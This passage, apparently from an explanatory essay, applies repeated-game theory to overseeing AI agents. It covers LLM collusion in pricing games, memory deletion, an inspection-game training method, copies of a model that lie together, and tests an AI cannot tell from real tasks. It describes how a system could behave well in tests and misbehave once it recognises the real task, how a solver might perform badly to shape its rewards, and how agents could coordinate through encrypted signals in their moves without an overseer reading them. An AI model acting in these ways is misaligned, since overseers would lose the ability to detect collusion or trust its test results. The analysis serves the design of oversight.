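The payoffs can't easily explain the difference, since they were the same for both models. The two models behaved more alike in a one-round version where Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player a personality, such as that of a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. An overseer that wants predictable agents may therefore need to specify their attitudes in more detail than a payoff table does. Both models date from before 2026, so the specific results are out of date, but the method is still useful. Before relying on a regime, an overseer could run the same game with different models and differently worded instructions to check whether the agents still respond to the incentives.

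### A memory that others can edit

In the theorems, each agent remembers what it has seen. A language model has access to earlier rounds only if they appear in its input or in notes it can consult. The pricing agents received the last 100 periods of market data and their own notes from the previous period. Someone decides what information the agent keeps, and can also change its behavior by editing its notes, as the implanted sentences show.

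GPT-4 responded strongly to its opponent's past moves when it could see them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. They then studied a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 8, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets nothing. When one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 did resume cooperating when it learned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

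GPT-4's defection in the last nine rounds looks like punishment, but it also earned a higher score. Against an opponent that cooperates whatever happens, defecting in those rounds earns 90 points, while cooperating earns 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what this opponent would do, it defected in every round. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 conditioned its choices on past play, but not whether it was punishing the opponent or acting in its own interest.

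GPT-4 was much worse at taking turns. In another game, two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other option gives the reverse. Human players often alternate, which gives each an average of 8.5. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it 10, so they matched only half the time and it averaged 5. It could predict the partner's next move correctly from round 5 onwards, but it used the prediction only when the instructions asked it to predict before choosing. A model with this weakness would be poor at schemes like the one in which two bidders take turns winning a licence. But one change in the instructions reduced the weakness, so an overseer should not rely on it to prevent such schemes.

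An overseer that controls memory can weaken collusion without weakening its own penalties, by deleting the agents' records between rounds and keeping its own. To impose a penalty later, the overseer has to remember the violation, but the agent only has to expect the penalty. To sustain a joint lie, the agents have to remember, or find out, what their partners did. If the two experts' records are deleted in this way, neither notices when the other departs from the joint lie, so no discount factor below 1 can sustain it.

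Deleting an agent's notes is not enough if it can learn what happened earlier from its surroundings. A pricing agent could look up old prices, and a coding agent could leave comments in a file for the next agent. Deleting notes also does not help if two systems lie because their training taught them to, rather than because each fears the other's response.

### How much the future counts

None of these experiments measured a model's discount factor. High prices in the pricing game are consistent with any δ above 0.4, and also with agents that do not weigh the future in this way. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when they instructed agents to discount the future, but the agents may not have followed this instruction when setting prices.

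An overseer could test this by changing the chance of another round. In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation when

δ ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

In one possible test, two copies of a model play the game many times, and a random draw after each round ends the game with a known probability. If the model values the rounds equally, cooperation should be sustainable when the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent. If it values each later round at only half as much as the one before, the chance must be at least 80 per cent. If the model starts to cooperate somewhere between these values, that point would indicate roughly how much it discounts the future. If it cooperates equally often at every continuation probability, the discount factor δ would not describe its behaviour. The test is imperfect because mutual defection is an equilibrium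 at every discount factor, so a patient model might still defect.

Even a good measurement might apply only to one set of instructions, because the operator can change the agent's goal, including whether to seek profit over a day or over a decade. The operator may therefore control both the agent's time preference and the chance that it continues to exist, two of the ingredients of δ described earlier.

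### Incentives that work through training

An AI system can respond to rewards without thinking about the future, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to this process. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver gets a reward A if the answer passes the check or goes unchecked, and M if the auditor catches a bad answer. It also gains Ω from giving a bad answer, for instance because earlier training favoured answers that merely sounded convincing. The auditor gets C for catching a bad answer, loses K for every check, and loses a further L if the answer it checked was good.

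As in the earlier game between developer and regulator, both sides randomise in equilibrium:

share of good answers = (C − K)/(C + L),

share of answers checked = Ω/(A − M).

Suppose C = 1, K = 0.1, L = 0.2, Ω = 0.5, A = 1 and M = −1. Then 75 per cent of answers are good and the auditor checks 25 per cent. If M falls to −4, the auditor checks only 10 per cent, but the share of good answers stays the same. Raising the auditor's reward C to 4 increases that share to 93 per cent.

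The overseer would prefer good answers without any checks, but that is not an equilibrium. Once all answers are good, the auditor learns to stop checking, and then the solver learns to give bad answers again. Training also changes both systems gradually and need not lead them to the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training.

They tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in both roles. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor then writes a test that it expects the program to fail, or abstains. The overseer values the results as follows:

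| Result | Value to the overseer |
| --- | --- |
| Correct program, no objection | 1 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, nobody notices | −1 |

These values determine how confident the solver should be before it answers. If the auditor never objects, an attempt is worth more than abstaining when its chance of success is above 55 per cent. If the auditor catches half of the wrong programs and raises no false alarms, this threshold falls to 28 per cent.

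In each of the 80 training stages, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the solver and auditor. The solver trained first while the auditor stayed fixed, and then they swapped. Both were trained with group-relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. After each stage, the controller measured the overseer's average value on separate problems. It favoured reward sets that had done well recently, but sometimes tried those it had less data on.

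The solver submitted a wrong program on 28.6 per cent of problems, down from 61.9 per cent. With fixed rewards the share stayed at about 60 per cent, and training the solver alone did no better. On 400 new problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the share was 56.8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward.

Part of this improvement came from the solver answering less often. On the new problems, its answers were more reliable when it gave them, but it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver with the simple fixed reward, and the overseer's average value was lower too. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

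The controller is a kind of regime, since earlier results determine later rewards. But the agents are not patient players like those in the theorems. The training rewards each answer separately, so the solver has no reason to give up reward on one problem to get better terms later. A solver that understood the controller and cared about later stages might make that trade, for example by performing badly under reward sets it disliked. The experiment does not show how the method would work against such a solver.

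### One player or many?

Each price in the pricing experiment came from a separate call to a language model. Each call received notes that the instructions described as the work of "a previous copy of yourself". No single call lasted long enough to benefit from a high price in the next period, but the sequence of calls behaved somewhat like one seller with a long-term plan. The player was therefore the model together with its instructions, notes and market records.

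When a developer replaces a model, the repeated game may continue almost unchanged if the new model inherits the old one's goal and notes, whereas deleting the notes may remove the old player even if the model stays. A penalty attached to a model's name can therefore miss the player. In the earlier example, a 24 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter a developer that would lose a benefit worth €0.9bn after a violation. If the developer could regain its clean record by relaunching its system under a new name for €0.1bn, the required chance would rise to 38 per cent. A regulator should therefore attach the record to the company or the deployment, since both are harder to replace than a model.

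Copies cause the opposite problem, because several apparent players may act as one. Given the same information, two copies of a model may nearly always make the same choice. In the example of the two experts and one worthwhile task, honesty is the dominant strategy in a single round. But if both experts always make the same choice, each gets 0 if they are honest and 1 if they lie.

Suppose an expert believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability m. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, it expects a payoff of m − (1 − m) from lying and 2(1 − m) from honesty, so lying looks better when m is above 3/4. Kovarik and colleagues point out that decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is rational, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's. An overseer has a problem whichever side is right, because training that rewarded the pair for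 its total payoff would also favour lying.

Copies also undermine mechanisms that need three or more agents. Maskin's mechanism and Lee and Sabourian's regime both rely on a single agent to expose a lie that all the agents would otherwise tell. Three copies with the same instructions are unlikely to include such an agent. The overseer would do better with systems from different developers, or at least systems that have different goals and gain from exposing one another.

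### Simulations and tests that look real

An overseer can also run copies of a system so that it behaves as though a single decision were part of a repeated game, as the agents described earlier do when they watch simulations of their own encounter. One simulation would not be enough. Agents that had watched it would know that they were real and that their choice could no longer influence anyone, so they would defect.

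When simulations are nested, the innermost one corresponds to the first round of a repeated game and the real encounter to the last. Only the real encounter has payoffs, but no agent knows whether its own encounter is the real one. If each attempt to simulate succeeds with probability p, an agent's chance of being real is 1 − p, regardless of what it has seen so far.

Suppose p = 0.9 and the agents play the developers' prisoner's dilemma with trigger strategies. An agent that skimps has a 10 per cent chance of being real and getting 5. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the real agents will see that it skimped and get 1 each. It expects 1.4 from skimping, compared with 3 from testing thoroughly. The possibility of being simulated deters skimping only if the agent cares about the real payoffs even while it is in a simulation, and cannot tell whether it is in one. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge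 that a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals this.

The same uncertainty can make ordinary tests more effective, even if the overseer's only punishment is refusing to use a system. Suppose the overseer gives an AI system n tests, then gives it one real task only if it behaved well in every test. The system cannot tell the tests from the real task and remembers none of them. Its payoff is 1 if it does the real task honestly, 1 + g if it misbehaves on the real task, and 0 if it fails a test.

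Since every occasion looks the same, the system can only choose one probability x of misbehaving each time. Its expected payoff is

(1 − x)ⁿ (1 + gx).

If g is at most n, this is highest at x = 0, so the system always behaves well. Otherwise the best choice is x = (g − n)/(g(n + 1)). For g = 10, the results are:

| Tests | Chance of misbehaving each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of misbehaving in the real task |
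| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 56% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 65% | 5% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The tests exclude some systems that misbehave and make the others behave better. Both effects depend on the system not remembering earlier tests and being unable to tell a test from the real task. A system that remembered ten tests, and knew there were only ten, would behave well in all of them and misbehave in the real task. A system that recognised the real task 30 per cent of the time, and never mistook a test for it, could misbehave on those occasions without risk, however many tests came before.

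The calculation also assumes that the system wants to be used and follows the plan that looks best before the tests begin. The system reaches the same decision point several times without knowing how often it has been there, which game theorists call *absentmindedness*. They disagree about what such an agent should believe. In Kovarik and colleagues' simulations, the problem doesn't arise when agents act, because each agent sees how many simulations ran inside its own.

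### What limited computation changes

The folk theorem establishes that equilibria exist, but not how hard they are to find. Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 that, with three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game can be as hard as finding one for a single round, a problem with no known fast general method. An overseer worried about collusion among many AI systems might find this reassuring.

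Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, showed that the difficulty disappears under assumptions that suit computers better. Their players can do only a limited amount of computation but have some memory, and secure public-key encryption exists. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, while only the holder of a matching secret key can read it. Patient players can then find an approximate equilibrium quickly. It has three phases:

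1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If one of them deviates, the others publish encryption keys and use them to share a secret random number.
3. They use this number to coordinate their punishment, so that the deviator cannot predict what they will do.

The punishers need the secret because they may have to randomise together to hold the deviator to its lowest payoff. They can share it without a separate channel by using one action for 0 and another for 1, and sending the keys and the encrypted number through their moves in the game. An overseer that watches every move would see the exchange but could not read the secret. Halpern and colleagues also give a version, with shorter punishments and frequent key changes, in which players are willing to carry out the punishments. These results concern idealised machines and are not based on observations of language models.

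Limited computation can also weaken the overseer's position in finite games. When the two experts knew which round was last, neither would lie in it, and so, by backward induction, neither would lie in any earlier round. But Halpern and colleagues note earlier results showing that players with limited resources can cooperate in equilibrium in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, a player that cannot count the rounds cannot plan to defect only in the last one. For the two experts, cooperating with each other means lying, so announcing the last round may not keep agents with limited computation honest.

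An overseer has good reason to close the obvious communication channels between agents. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, published in 2026, in which language models colluded by communicating with each other. But closing these channels does not show that the agents are independent, because they may still communicate through their moves.
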